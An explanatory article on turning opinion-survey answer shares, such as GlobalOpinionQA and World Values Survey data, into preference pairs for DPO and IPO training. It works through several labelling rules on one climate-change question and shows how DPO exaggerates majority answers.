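# Simulated preference labels: building preference datasets from survey distributions instead of human annotators

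## How survey answers can stand in for annotators

Preference training is a late stage in building a chat assistant. Developers take a language model that has already learned to continue text and train it to give replies people prefer. This requires a preference dataset, a large collection of preference pairs. Each pair is a prompt with two replies, one marked chosen and the other rejected. These marks normally come from a human annotator who reads both replies and picks the better one.

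Since at least 2024, some researchers have taken preference labels from opinion surveys instead of from annotators. If 56% of a country's respondents gave a certain answer to a survey question, the researcher uses that share to compute or sample a simulated label for replies that express the answer. The respondents never saw those replies, and they often answered the question years earlier for some other purpose. Researchers convert answers into labels in quite different ways, and what a model trained on the labels ends up aligned to depends on the method.

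### What annotators supply, and what training does with it

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way to collect preference labels. A developer takes a model that has had supervised fine-tuning (training on examples of good replies), samples two replies to each prompt, and asks human labellers to pick one. Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the winning reply and $y_l$ is the losing one.

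To learn from these picks one needs an assumption about where they come from. The common choice is the Bradley-Terry model. Each reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$, which nobody observes. Write $r_1$ and $r_2$ for the scores of two replies to the same prompt. The chance that the first reply beats the second is

$$P(\text{first wins}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

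Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give each reply a 50% chance, a difference of 0.24 gives the higher-scoring one 56%, and a difference of 2.2 gives it 90%.

The formula gives each reply one score and has no index for the person judging, so disagreement between people can only appear as chance variation around a common score. Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) object in *No Preference Left Behind* that standard methods treat conflicting preferences "as noise rather than meaningful variations to model".

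The older way to use the pairs is to fit a separate reward model to them and then run reinforcement learning against it. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs directly. Its loss starts from the gain of a reply, which measures on a logarithmic scale how much more probable the reply has become since preference training began:

$$g(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

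$\pi_\theta(y)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to reply $y$ after the prompt $x$, and $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters. $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the probability of the same reply under the reference model, normally the fine-tuned model as it stood before preference training began. The loss for one pair is

$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)$$

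and training minimises its average over the preference dataset. The loss falls when the winning reply gains probability relative to the reference model and the losing reply loses it. So the reference model is the baseline: a reply that was already likely earns nothing for staying likely.

The positive number $\beta$ comes from the objective behind DPO, which is to maximise reward minus $\beta$ times a penalty for departing from the reference model. A large $\beta$ makes departures expensive. Some arithmetic shows how much this matters for labels meant to carry a percentage. Take a prompt with only two possible replies, equally likely under the reference model, and suppose 56% of the labels favour the first. The loss is lowest when $\beta$ times the log of the trained model's odds equals 0.24. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model gives the first reply 56% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$ the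 log odds have to be 2.4, and it gives that reply about 92% of the time. (Real training involves many possible replies and usually stops short of the minimum, but the direction is the same.)

Nothing in the loss depends on who put the two replies in order, and that is what makes room for surveys.

### The surveys

The most common source is GlobalOpinionQA. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues compiled it at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023). Of its 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 come from the Global Attitudes surveys of the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, and 353 come from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey (WVS), a long-running academic project. Pew designs its surveys centrally, hires local firms to run them, and aims for nationally representative samples.

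For each question and country, Durmus and colleagues divided the number of respondents who chose an option by the number who answered. The result is an answer share, and the shares for one question form its survey distribution. Anthropic released these shares but not individual responses, so users cannot see how one person answered two questions. Anthropic's *Dataset Card for GlobalOpinionQA* lists four columns: the question, the options, the percentages by country and the source survey. There is no column for the year.

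The World Values Survey (WVS) itself publishes individual answers, which are much more detailed than the share of people who chose each answer. Each country must draw a probability sample of at least 1,200 adults. Interviewers mostly asked the questions face to face in the 2017–2022 wave, though the WVS lists exceptions such as the United States (web and telephone) and Japan (web and post). *WorldValuesBench* (Zhao, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) used a file with one row per participant and one column per question, including age, sex, education, religion and income. Researchers can compute shares from this file, but they can't reconstruct each participant's answers from the shares alone.

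The European Values Study (EVS) shares a core questionnaire with the WVS, and the two projects publish a combined file. GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* covers 156,658 people in 92 countries and territories, 59,438 from the EVS and 97,220 from the WVS. (Zhao and colleagues give 94,728 for the WVS wave because they used a version from before India and Uzbekistan were added in 2024.) *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) builds preference pairs from the combined file and calls it the Integrated Values Survey (IVS). According to the EVS announcement *new dataset versions*, that name belongs to a larger merged file that goes back to 1981.

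All of these answers are getting old. A new WVS wave began in January 2024, with interviews planned into 2026, according to the University of Michigan's *WVS World Values Survey*. The European Values Study's new fieldwork starts in December 2025, according to its *Survey 2026*.

### From a survey question to a preference pair

One question in GlobalOpinionQA is whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. In the United States, 41.2% of respondents chose the strong economy, compared with 48.67% in Turkey and 83.08% in Russia. To turn this into preference pairs, a researcher rewrites the question as something a user might type to an assistant. A language model then writes a reply for each answer option, so that one reply argues for the economy and another for democracy. The researcher uses the survey shares to label the preferred reply in each pair. In a dataset meant to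 represent Russia, the economy reply is preferred in most of its pairs. In one for the United States, it is preferred in about four out of ten, if the researcher follows the shares proportionally.

Yao and colleagues did almost exactly this. They had GPT-3.5 paraphrase GlobalOpinionQA questions in various styles and write a reply for each answer. They then drew the chosen answers to match a country's survey distribution and the rejected answers at random. *A-IPO* (2025) uses the same two stages with the US figures. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024), an early case of preference training on opinion data, adds a group's name or description to the prompt. This lets a single model learn opposite orderings of the same two replies for different groups.

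Labels can also follow the most common answer every time, or each pair can follow one respondent. Agarwal and colleagues take the second approach, which is possible only because the IVS has a row for each respondent. They give a language model one person's demographic profile and answers to a group of related questions. The model then writes a user's dilemma, a reply in line with those answers and a plausible reply that conflicts with them.

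Every version treats a respondent's opinion about an issue as a judgment of a whole piece of text. Respondents judged only the answer options, but a training algorithm also learns from the reply's tone, length and supporting arguments.

### Cost, reach and a known target

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls high-quality pairwise annotation "cost-prohibitive". Survey data can reduce this cost because a few hundred questions can yield many training examples. Yao and colleagues generated 176,905 examples from 469 questions with US answers. Using a language model to write the replies still costs money, however. Agarwal and colleagues stopped at 2,000 respondents and roughly 500,000 pairs because converting the whole IVS would have cost too much.

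Surveys also cover countries where annotators are hard to recruit. PRISM, a dataset of human preferences, has participants from 75 countries, but Agarwal and colleagues point out that over 65% of them are white and more than 40% are from the US or UK. Community Alignment, a newer dataset with 3,500 annotators, covers five countries, three of them non-Western. The recruitment platform Prolific did not have enough participants in Malaysia or Zimbabwe for Agarwal and colleagues to have people judge their finished models there. The IVS has nationally representative samples from both countries.

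Surveys also give a method a known target. Ordinary annotations don't show how the wider population would have voted on a pair, but a survey provides the percentages beforehand. A researcher can then measure how far a model's answers are from them, usually with the Jensen-Shannon distance (JSD), which is 0 when two distributions are identical. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) scores reward models this way against the GlobalOpinionQA answer shares of four countries, and *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) uses 2,088 of that dataset's questions as reference distributions. A good score against the survey that supplied the labels shows that training worked, but not that the labels were the right ones to train on.

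### Labels from other sources

Simulated labels are easy to confuse with AI feedback because language models write the replies in these datasets. In AI feedback, a model also judges the replies. Rafailov and colleagues describe people writing a rubric and a language model using it to label the pairs, so the labels reflect both the rubric and the model's training. A simulated label is instead based on what people told an interviewer. The distinction is less clear in PLURAL, where a model has to infer what a person's answers imply for a dilemma the survey never mentioned.

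Labels from a synthetic reward function involve no people. A researcher who wants to test an algorithm writes down a formula for the score $r(x,y)$ and samples winners from the Bradley-Terry model. This is useful because the true scores are known exactly, but the researcher made them up.

A third practice works in the opposite direction, with a language model playing the respondent and producing the survey answers. Zhao and colleagues gave four models a person's country, education and type of residence and asked them to predict that person's ratings. The best, GPT-3.5 Turbo, came reasonably close to the human distribution on 75% of the questions, and the weakest on 11.1%. Newer models may do better. When Durmus and colleagues asked an Anthropic model how someone from Russia would judge sex between unmarried adults, it assigned 73.9% probability to "morally unacceptable", an answer that about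 31% of Russians gave. Preference labels built on that output would have taught a stereotype to any model trained on them. The PERSONA dataset, which *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes, is another example of this practice because its feedback comes from 1,500 synthetic personas.

### Use by developers

The documented use of GlobalOpinionQA by a developer is measurement. Durmus and colleagues put the questions to an Anthropic model to find out whose opinions its answers resembled, and Anthropic's dataset card gives the same purpose. To correct the skew they found, Durmus and colleagues suggest more multilingual training text, feedback from people of diverse backgrounds and more inclusive written principles, but not training on the survey shares. The training experiments used small open models. Yao and colleagues used GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B,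 and Agarwal and colleagues mainly used Llama-3.1-8B. A released model could still have survey-derived labels in its training data, but the published results concern research models.

### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three aims for a model that has learned that people disagree. Under Overton pluralism, the model presents all the reasonable answers to a question, either as a set or combined in one reply. Under steerable pluralism, it faithfully adopts a particular perspective when directed to. Under distributional pluralism, its answers, sampled many times, vary as a population's answers do. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that any claim to meet one of these aims must also name the population: everyone, a country or region, or a subgroup.

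Survey shares fit distributional pluralism most naturally, because they are already a distribution for the model to match. Training a separate model for each country, or putting the country in the prompt, is closer to steerable pluralism. Overton pluralism requires a list of the answers reasonable people give, but hardly needs the percentages.

Matching a population's views may not be desirable, though. Rafailov and colleagues note in passing that a model should know about a misconception that half the population believes, but should not assert it in half its replies. This objection is strongest for questions of fact, which are common in surveys. Agarwal and colleagues drop questions about how the world is, such as whether elections are fair, and keep those about what people ought to do.

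## One survey question turned into pairs by four rules

Yao and colleagues print one survey question with its full set of answer shares, which makes it a convenient test case. The question asks respondents to rate the European Union's response to global climate change. "Somewhat good" received 56% of the answers, "somewhat bad" 24%, "very bad" 8% and "very good" 6%. The remaining 6% did not know or refused to say.

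Suppose a language model has written one reply for each of the five answers. These replies form ten pairs, and each pair needs a winner. The survey doesn't directly provide the winners because each respondent picked only one of the five answers. For example, someone who chose "somewhat good" didn't say whether they preferred "very good" to "very bad". Most labelling rules fill in these missing preferences, and the four rules below do so differently enough to produce different winners.

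### The top answer beats a random other

The simplest rule marks the reply giving the most common answer as chosen and another reply, picked at random, as rejected. Ramesh and colleagues label their GlobalOpinionQA pairs this way. For the climate question, "somewhat good" appears in every pair and is always chosen. The six possible pairs without it never occur, so the labels contain no information about whether "very good" should be preferred to "very bad".

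This rule treats the most common answer as the population's only preference and all other answers as equally bad. The 44% who said something else have no influence on the labels, and a country where 99% chose "somewhat good" would produce the same dataset. The labels also depend on how finely the survey divides the answers. If it had offered three shades of "somewhat good" and the 56% had split evenly among them, each shade would have about 19%. "Somewhat bad" would then be the most common answer, at 24%, and would win every pair.

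Labels this one-sided cause trouble for DPO. In the Bradley-Terry model a reply wins with certainty only if its score is infinitely higher than its rival's. So the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the two gains widens, whatever the value of $\beta$. Ramesh and colleagues, following Azar and colleagues, note that DPO then tends to ignore the penalty for leaving the reference model and to learn a deterministic policy. Their survey experiments use Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) instead, whose loss for one pair is

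$$\ell_{\text{IPO}} = \Big( g(y_w) - g(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta} \Big)^2$$

IPO now trains the model toward a fixed gap of $1/(2\beta)$ between the gains, so $\beta$ affects the result again. Starting from five equally likely replies, ideal IPO training on these labels produces "somewhat good" 97% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$ and 29% with $\beta = 1$. Both figures would be the same whether the answer's survey share were 30% or 99%, as long as it remained the most common answer.

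### The winner drawn by share

Yao and colleagues draw the chosen answer by share and the rejected one at random from the rest. Write $p_i$ for the share of answer $i$ and $k$ for the number of answers, and take "at random" to mean with equal chances. A pair with $i$ chosen and $j$ rejected comes up with probability $p_i/(k-1)$, and the reverse with probability $p_j/(k-1)$. The factor $1/(k-1)$ cancels, so among all the pairs that set $i$ against $j$,

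$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

"Somewhat good" therefore beats "somewhat bad" in $0.56/0.80$ of their pairs, or 70%. "Very good" beats "very bad" in $0.06/0.14$ of theirs, or 43%.

A small change in the sampling moves these numbers a lot. Suppose the researcher draws the rejected answer by share too, from the four that remain. The probability of $i$ over $j$ becomes $p_i \cdot p_j/(1-p_i)$ and the probability of the reverse becomes $p_j \cdot p_i/(1-p_j)$. The product $p_i p_j$ cancels this time, leaving

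$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1-p_j}{(1-p_i)+(1-p_j)}$$

"Somewhat good" now beats "somewhat bad" in $0.76/1.20$ of their pairs, or 63%, because a popular answer appears more often both as the winner and as the loser.

One further step destroys the signal completely. If the researcher draws both answers independently from the survey and throws away the ties, $i$ over $j$ and $j$ over $i$ both have probability $p_i p_j$. Every pair comes out 50–50. (A dataset description saying only that "answers follow the survey distribution" would fit this useless version perfectly well, so how the rejected answer gets into the pair matters.)

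The formula $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$ describes a sampling procedure, but it would also describe how people vote if they followed the standard discrete choice model. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) uses this model, in which every alternative $i$ has a weight $\theta_i$. The chance of picking $i$ from a set is $\theta_i$ divided by the sum of the weights in that set. When all five climate answers are on offer, that chance is the survey share, so the weights are the shares. When only $i$ and $j$ are on offer, the chance of picking $i$ is therefore $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$.

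This model makes a strong assumption, called independence from irrelevant alternatives, that the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on offer. That is hard to believe for "very good" against "very bad". If we leave out the don't-knows and assume that everyone who said "somewhat bad" would pick "very bad" in a straight choice between the extremes, about two in five of the people who said "somewhat good" would also have to pick "very bad" for "very good" to get only 43%. Presumably very few would. The share for "very good" is small mostly because a milder positive answer was available.

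### The nearer answer wins

Another rule uses the order of the answers and has each respondent prefer the reply closer to their own position. This is the ideal point model from psychology, which *PAL* (2024) attributes to Coombs. Ramesh, Yao, Agarwal and their respective colleagues all label pairs in other ways, but the rule shows how much the labels depend on which rule is used.

For "very good" against "very bad", the 62% of respondents who answered positively (6% + 56%) count for "very good", and the 32% who answered negatively (24% + 8%) count for "very bad". Excluding the don't-knows, "very good" wins $0.62/0.94$ of the pairs, or 66%. It won only 43% when the winner was drawn by share, so the two rules produce opposite winners from the same interviews.

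Respondents who answered "don't know" have no place on the scale, so the rule excludes them. If they chose between the two replies at random instead, the figure would be 65%. *PAL* also treats a choice as less noisy when one item is much nearer than the other, and a soft version of the rule can include that. If the four opinions are numbered 5, 4, 2 and 1, and each respondent picks the nearer reply with probability $\sigma(\text{difference in distance})$, "Very good" wins 62% of the time.

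Those numbers are an assumption, because the rule needs distances between answers and the survey gives only their order. On an evenly spaced scale of 4, 3, 2 and 1, "somewhat good" is one step from both "very good" and "somewhat bad", so the rule can't determine which of the two a person who chose "somewhat good" prefers. Numbering the answers 5, 4, 2 and 1 leaves a gap for the neutral option that the question didn't offer, which makes "very good" nearer. If ties count as half a vote for each answer, "very good" gets 36% of the votes against "somewhat bad" on the even scale and 66% on the scale with the gap.

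In *Hidden Distances*, Knudsen, Høst-Madsen and colleagues (2026) studied how much spacing matters in the Kandidattest, a Danish website that matches voters with candidates by comparing their answers to 29 policy statements. The site offers four degrees of agreement and leaves a gap where a neutral answer would go, for the reason given above. Knudsen and colleagues simulated 10,000 voters from the candidates' own answers and varied the distance between "agree" and "strongly agree", and between "disagree" and "strongly disagree". Doubling these distances, which makes the four options evenly spaced, changed the top candidate for 37.7% of the simulated voters and the top party for 21.9%, even though everyone's answers stayed the same. They say neither spacing has an empirical basis, since researchers don't know how far apart people take the options to be.

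Yao and colleagues also number the climate answers 5, 4, 2 and 1, with "don't know" at 0, but they use the numbers only as class labels. Treating the differences between the numbers as distances would put undecided respondents closest to those who said "very bad".

The table gives the chance that the first-named answer wins under each rule. The nearer-answer columns leave out the don't-knows and split ties.

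| Pair | Top answer wins | Winner by share | Both by share, no repeats | Nearer answer, gap in the middle | Nearer answer, even steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somewhat good v. somewhat bad | 1 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Somewhat good v. very good | 1 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Somewhat good v. very bad | 1 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Somewhat bad v. very bad | no pairs | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
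| Very good v. somewhat bad | no pairs | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Very good v. very bad | no pairs | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

"Somewhat good" beats every other answer in all the columns, but only by coincidence. The nearer-answer rule favours the answer in the middle of the population, even if few people chose it. Suppose 40% had said "very good", 25% "somewhat good" and 35% "somewhat bad". Drawing the winner by share makes "very good" the favourite, since it beats "somewhat good" in 62% of their pairs. Under the nearer-answer rule, "somewhat good" beats "very good" by 60 to 40 and "somewhat bad" by 65 to 35, although the fewest people chose it.

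Nearer-answer labels also don't fit the Bradley-Terry model. On the scale with the gap, the odds are 14.7 to 1 for "somewhat good" over "very good", and 1.9 to 1 for "very good" over "very bad". In a Bradley-Terry model these odds multiply, so the odds for "somewhat good" over "very bad" should be about 28 to 1, but in the labels they are 1.9 to 1.

When pairs contradict each other like this, DPO fits a compromise that depends on how often each pair occurs. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives an example in which DPO reverses its ranking of two replies when a third reply's frequency in the data rises from 2% to 4%. Collecting more data does not fix this. Something similar can happen with the climate question. If all six pairs of opinions are equally common, the best-fitting scores rank the answers by their average win rate, which is 53% for "somewhat bad" and 46%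 for "very good". A model starting from equally likely replies would then favour "somewhat bad", although "very good" wins 66% of their direct comparisons. The order reverses if the data includes that pair often enough.

### Each respondent's own answer wins

The last rule counts each respondent's answer as preferred to every other option and records who gave it. Someone who said "somewhat good" contributes four pairs, in which that answer beats each of the other options. The rule leaves out the six possible pairs among those other options, since the answer doesn't show which of them the respondent prefers. Like the other rules, it assumes that people prefer replies that express their own opinion.

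This rule adds information only if the dataset records who gave each answer. Without the identities, the pooled pairs contain wins for $i$ over $j$ in proportion to $p_i$ and wins for $j$ over $i$ in proportion to $p_j$. The share of wins for $i$ is therefore $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$, the same as when the winner is drawn by share. This means the formula can also be interpreted without assuming independence from irrelevant alternatives, as the share among respondents who chose either $i$ or $j$. For example, the 43% for "very good" against "very bad" counts only the 14% of respondents who gave one of those two answers and treats everyone else as abstaining. The label correctly summarizes that small group, but it would be a mistake to read it as how the whole country would vote.

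Keeping the identities lets a model learn opposite orderings for different people, but only if their prompts differ. Two respondents with the same profile and different answers produce identical prompts with opposite labels, so the pooled formula applies again within that profile. If every profile had the same 56–24–8–6–6 split, keeping the identities would make no difference.

Agarwal and colleagues modify the textbook version of this rule. Each respondent has separate scenarios, so two respondents need not share any pairs, and a language model picks the stance of the losing reply instead of drawing it at random. However, they train one model on the pooled respondents of each country, so the model can learn about an individual only from what the scenario reveals.

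### Why DPO exaggerates the majority

If a researcher draws the winner by share and trains with DPO, the trained model generally won't give each answer about as often as the respondents did, even though the labels reflect the survey in that an answer with a bigger share wins more often, in a known proportion. A few lines of algebra are enough to explain why.

The labels satisfy

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i+p_j} = \sigma(\log p_i - \log p_j)$$

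DPO predicts the same probability as $\sigma(\beta[g(i)-g(j)])$, where $g$ is again the gain over the reference model. With enough pairs, the average loss is lowest when the predicted chance of each result equals its actual frequency. That means

$$\beta\,[g(i)-g(j)] = \log p_i - \log p_j$$

for every pair at once. Setting $g(i) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log p_i + c$ for some constant $c$ satisfies all ten equations. Undoing the logarithm in the gain gives

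$$\pi_\theta(i) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(i)\; p_i^{1/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove this result for two replies, and for many replies when a single set of scores explains all the choices. Labels drawn by share meet that condition by construction. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) derives the two-reply version directly from the DPO loss, as a ratio: the reference model's odds times the label odds to the power $1/\beta$.

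The formula moves the model away from the survey through the exponent and the reference model, which multiplies the shares.

With $\beta = 1$ and a uniform reference, meaning one that gives all five replies equal probability, the formula returns the survey exactly, and "somewhat good" comes out at 56%. Now keep $\beta = 1$ but start from a reference model that already matches the survey. The formula multiplies each share by itself, and "somewhat good" rises to $0.3136/0.3848$, about 81%, while "very good" falls from 6% to under 1%. Training has counted the survey twice. This is a realistic worry, because developers often fine-tune on examples from the same source before they start DPO. (If the reference already matches, no finite $\beta$ leaves the match alone. The right amount of training on these labels is none.)

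The exponent distorts the shares more. Slocum and colleagues put the usual values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, so DPO raises the shares to the 10th power or higher. At $\beta = 0.1$ and a uniform reference, "somewhat good" has a probability of about 99.98%. "Somewhat bad", which almost a quarter of respondents chose, gets 0.02%, and "very bad" would appear about once in 280 million replies. In the earlier example with only two replies, the same 56% share became 92%. The probability is higher here because the 44% minority is split among four answers. Under a high power, the top answer's probability depends mostly on its ratio to the second most common answer, so a minority loses more when it is split.

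Narrow majorities also grow as $\beta$ shrinks, though more slowly. A 51–49 split becomes 60–40 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 98–2 at $\beta = 0.01$. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) uses the same split to describe the limiting case. With no penalty, which a small $\beta$ approximates, a model that maximises reward always gives the slightly better reply because that earns the highest average score.

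Slocum and colleagues trace the problem to a penalty that does two jobs. It keeps the model close to the reference, and it also keeps the model's replies varied. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the second job its own weight $\alpha$, and the solution becomes

$$\pi_\theta(i) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(i)^{\beta/\alpha}\; p_i^{1/\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the survey shares have an exponent of one however small $\beta$ is. For the climate question, with $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference that matches the survey, "somewhat good" would get 59%, compared with 99.99% under DPO. Ordinary DPO could also reproduce the survey if the labels were flattened. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a uniform reference, "somewhat good" would have to beat "somewhat bad" in 52% of their pairs instead of 70%, but labels so close to coin tosses would require a great many pairs to learn from.

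There is a case for exaggerating the majority. Slocum and colleagues found that their method worked best between standard training and $\alpha = 1$, and they suggest that noise in the data may be part of the reason. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in their dataset of ordinary human preferences, and much of that disagreement is probably error. Exaggerating the majority then helps cancel out mistakes, much as taking a vote does. This argument is much weaker for survey labels, because when 24% of respondents say the EU is doing a somewhat bad job, they probably think so. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* makes a similar distinction, calling for a model to match the spread of preferences only where there is no single correct answer.

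Yao and colleagues, whose DPO models did drift away from the survey, argue instead that when the same pair appears with both labels, the two loss terms offset each other and the model underweights minority preferences. As evidence, they cite the reward margin, $\beta[g(y_w)-g(y_l)]$, which stayed negative on pairs where the least common answer had won. But a perfect fit requires a negative margin on those pairs. When "very bad" beats "somewhat good", the correct margin is $\log(0.08/0.56)$, about −1.9, whatever the value of $\beta$. A model that reproduced the survey exactly, with $\beta = 1$ and a uniform reference, would have the same margin. Labels that offset each other pull the two gains together, which on its own would leave the model near its reference. The exponent seems a better explanation for the drift, since their $\beta$ was 0.1.

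### Where the ideal solution stops applying

The formula describes an ideal case with unlimited pairs, one fixed reply per answer, and a model that can assign any probabilities and is trained until it reaches the minimum loss. Training on a real dataset doesn't fully meet any of these conditions.

Rare answers are the first to run short of pairs. When the winner is chosen by share, "very good" meets "very bad" in only 3.5% of the pairs for the climate question. Yao and colleagues' larger US training set averages about 377 pairs per question, so the two answers would meet about 13 times. With a true rate of 43%, "very good" would win most of those 13 pairs about three times in ten, and the labels would then rank the two answers in the wrong order. The smaller set has about 31 pairs per question, so the two would meet roughly once. Indirect comparisons also inform the scores, which helps, but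 there is little direct evidence on minority answers.

Using one fixed reply per answer is an even bigger simplification. Having several replies per answer is harmless if each expresses its answer and all of them win equally often, but they may not. One example printed by Yao and colleagues comes from a question about whether respondents associate being nationalistic with the American people, to which 71% said yes. The reply written for "Yes" warns that nationalism can be divisive and expresses doubt that all Americans embrace it. The reply written for "No" makes much the same point. A label on that pair teaches the model very little about the opinion and may teach it something about phrasing.

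The DPO loss also does not constrain text outside the pairs. It fixes the ratios among the five replies, but the model can still move probability to a sixth. When Yao and colleagues put the climate question to GPT-2 Large after DPO training, it gave its opinion as "about right", which was not one of the answer options.

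## Majority labels and proportional labels from country opinion data

Two early experiments applied the first two of these rules to GlobalOpinionQA. Ramesh and colleagues (released May 2024) always chose each country's most common answer as the winner. Yao and colleagues (presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025) drew winners in proportion to the answer shares. Both teams used open models with fewer than three billion parameters, far smaller than the models behind current assistants, so their results are better evidence about the labelling rules than about how a current assistant would respond to them.

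### A forerunner without pairs

*Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) had already used 14 countries from the same dataset, without making pairs. Its method leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small second network on the model's internal representation of each question and answer. The network learns from some countries and can then be used on a new one. It receives the new country's answer shares for a few questions (15 when the language model is Alpaca-7B, 20 when it is Llama-2-13B-chat) and predicts the shares for the others. On average, its predictions scored 8.4% higher than those of the next best method, where the score is one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance (JSD).

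Zhao and colleagues compared their method with several others, including one close to what Yao and colleagues did later. It fine-tunes a separate model for each country on answers sampled in proportion to their survey shares. The proportional rule picks winners the same way, but here the sampled answer isn't paired with a loser. This worked better than prompting the model with a country's name. A reward model trained to predict the shares from the same few questions did worse, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that it overfitted.

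They also kept all the answer options of a question together, either in the part where the network sees the shares or in the part where it has to predict them. Each question it had to predict was therefore unseen, with none of its answer shares given as a hint about the others.

### Majority labels for five countries

Ramesh and colleagues wanted one model that serves several groups, including the one whose preferences are hardest to learn. They chose Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan as the groups and Gemma-2B as the model. The prompt names the country, gives the survey question and lists the answers as lettered options, and the model replies with a single letter. This avoids the problems of length and tone in written replies, but the model learns to fill in a questionnaire, and the experiment doesn't show how it would discuss the same issue with a user.

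The dataset has 572 items for Nigeria, 570 for Egypt, 376 for India, 309 for China and 712 for Japan. Training starts with one round of supervised fine-tuning, which treats the letter of each country's most common answer as correct. The resulting model then serves as the reference model for preference training on the majority labels.

Because the prompt names the country, learning one country's answers need not make a model worse at predicting another's. But some countries' answers are harder to learn than others. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all items, and a model can reach a low average while doing badly on one country.

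### How the training favours the worst-served country

Group Robust Identity Preference Optimization (GR-IPO) replaces the average with the worst case. Write $L_c(\theta)$ for the average IPO loss on the pairs of country $c$. The aim is

$$\min_\theta \max_c L_c(\theta)$$

A maximum over five countries is awkward to train on directly, because the worst country can change from one step to the next. Ramesh and colleagues therefore give each country a weight $w_c$. The weights are never negative and add up to one, and the problem becomes

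$$\min_\theta \max_{w} \sum_c w_c\, L_c(\theta)$$

Minimizing the largest possible weighted sum of the countries' losses has the same solution as minimizing the loss of the worst-off country, since the weights that make the sum largest put everything on that country. The problem is treated as a game in which one player adjusts the model to lower the sum and the other adjusts the weights to raise it.

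One step of the training goes as follows, with $N$ for the number of pairs overall and $N_c$ for the number from country $c$.

1. Draw a country with probability $N_c/N$, and then a pair from that country.
2. Compute the loss $\ell$ on that pair.
3. Multiply the country's weight by $\exp(\eta\,\ell\,N/N_c)$, where $\eta$ is a small step size.
4. Rescale all five weights so that they add up to one again.
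5. Adjust the model to reduce the loss on the pair, with the size of the adjustment multiplied by $w_c N/N_c$.

The factor $N/N_c$ corrects for unequal amounts of data. Japan comes up 2.3 times as often as China, so each Chinese pair counts 2.3 times as much as a Japanese one. On average, a country's weight grows at a rate that depends on its loss and not on its amount of data, and after the rescaling only differences in loss affect the weights. A country with a long run of high losses keeps a high weight for a while after the model has improved on it.

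The published settings indicate how fast the weights change. At the start the trained model equals the reference model, so neither letter has become more likely and the IPO loss on every pair is $(1/2\beta)^2$, or 2,500 with $\beta = 0.01$. The step size is $5 \times 10^{-7}$, so one Chinese pair raises China's weight by about 1% before rescaling, and one Japanese pair raises Japan's by about 0.4%. If one country's loss stayed 100 above another's, its weight would take roughly 14,000 steps to double.

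Ramesh and colleagues prove that the gap to the best possible worst-case loss shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of steps. The proof assumes a convex loss, as it is when training only the last layer of a language model, so it doesn't cover fine-tuning a whole network.

### Results over five seeds

Ramesh and colleagues compared GR-IPO with ordinary IPO over five runs that differed only in their random seed. On average, GR-IPO had lower loss and higher accuracy on the worst-served country, and a smaller gap between the best-served and worst-served countries. They show the sizes of these gains in charts but give no numbers in the text.

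There are two measures of accuracy. The first counts a pair as correct if the winning letter gained more probability than the losing letter relative to the reference model. The second only requires the winning letter to be the more probable of the two. Both methods improved on the second measure too, and GR-IPO again did better for the worst-served country.

Groups 2 and 5 did worst from the beginning, and GR-IPO raised their weights. If the numbers follow the order in which the paper lists the countries, these are Egypt and Japan. Japan has the most data of the five, so a shortage of training items can't be the reason. Ramesh and colleagues attribute the poor results to Gemma-2B, which after fine-tuning was already bad at telling the winning answer from the losing one for these two groups. This is a plausible use for GR-IPO, since a base model trained mostly on English text is likely to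 know some countries' opinions better than others.

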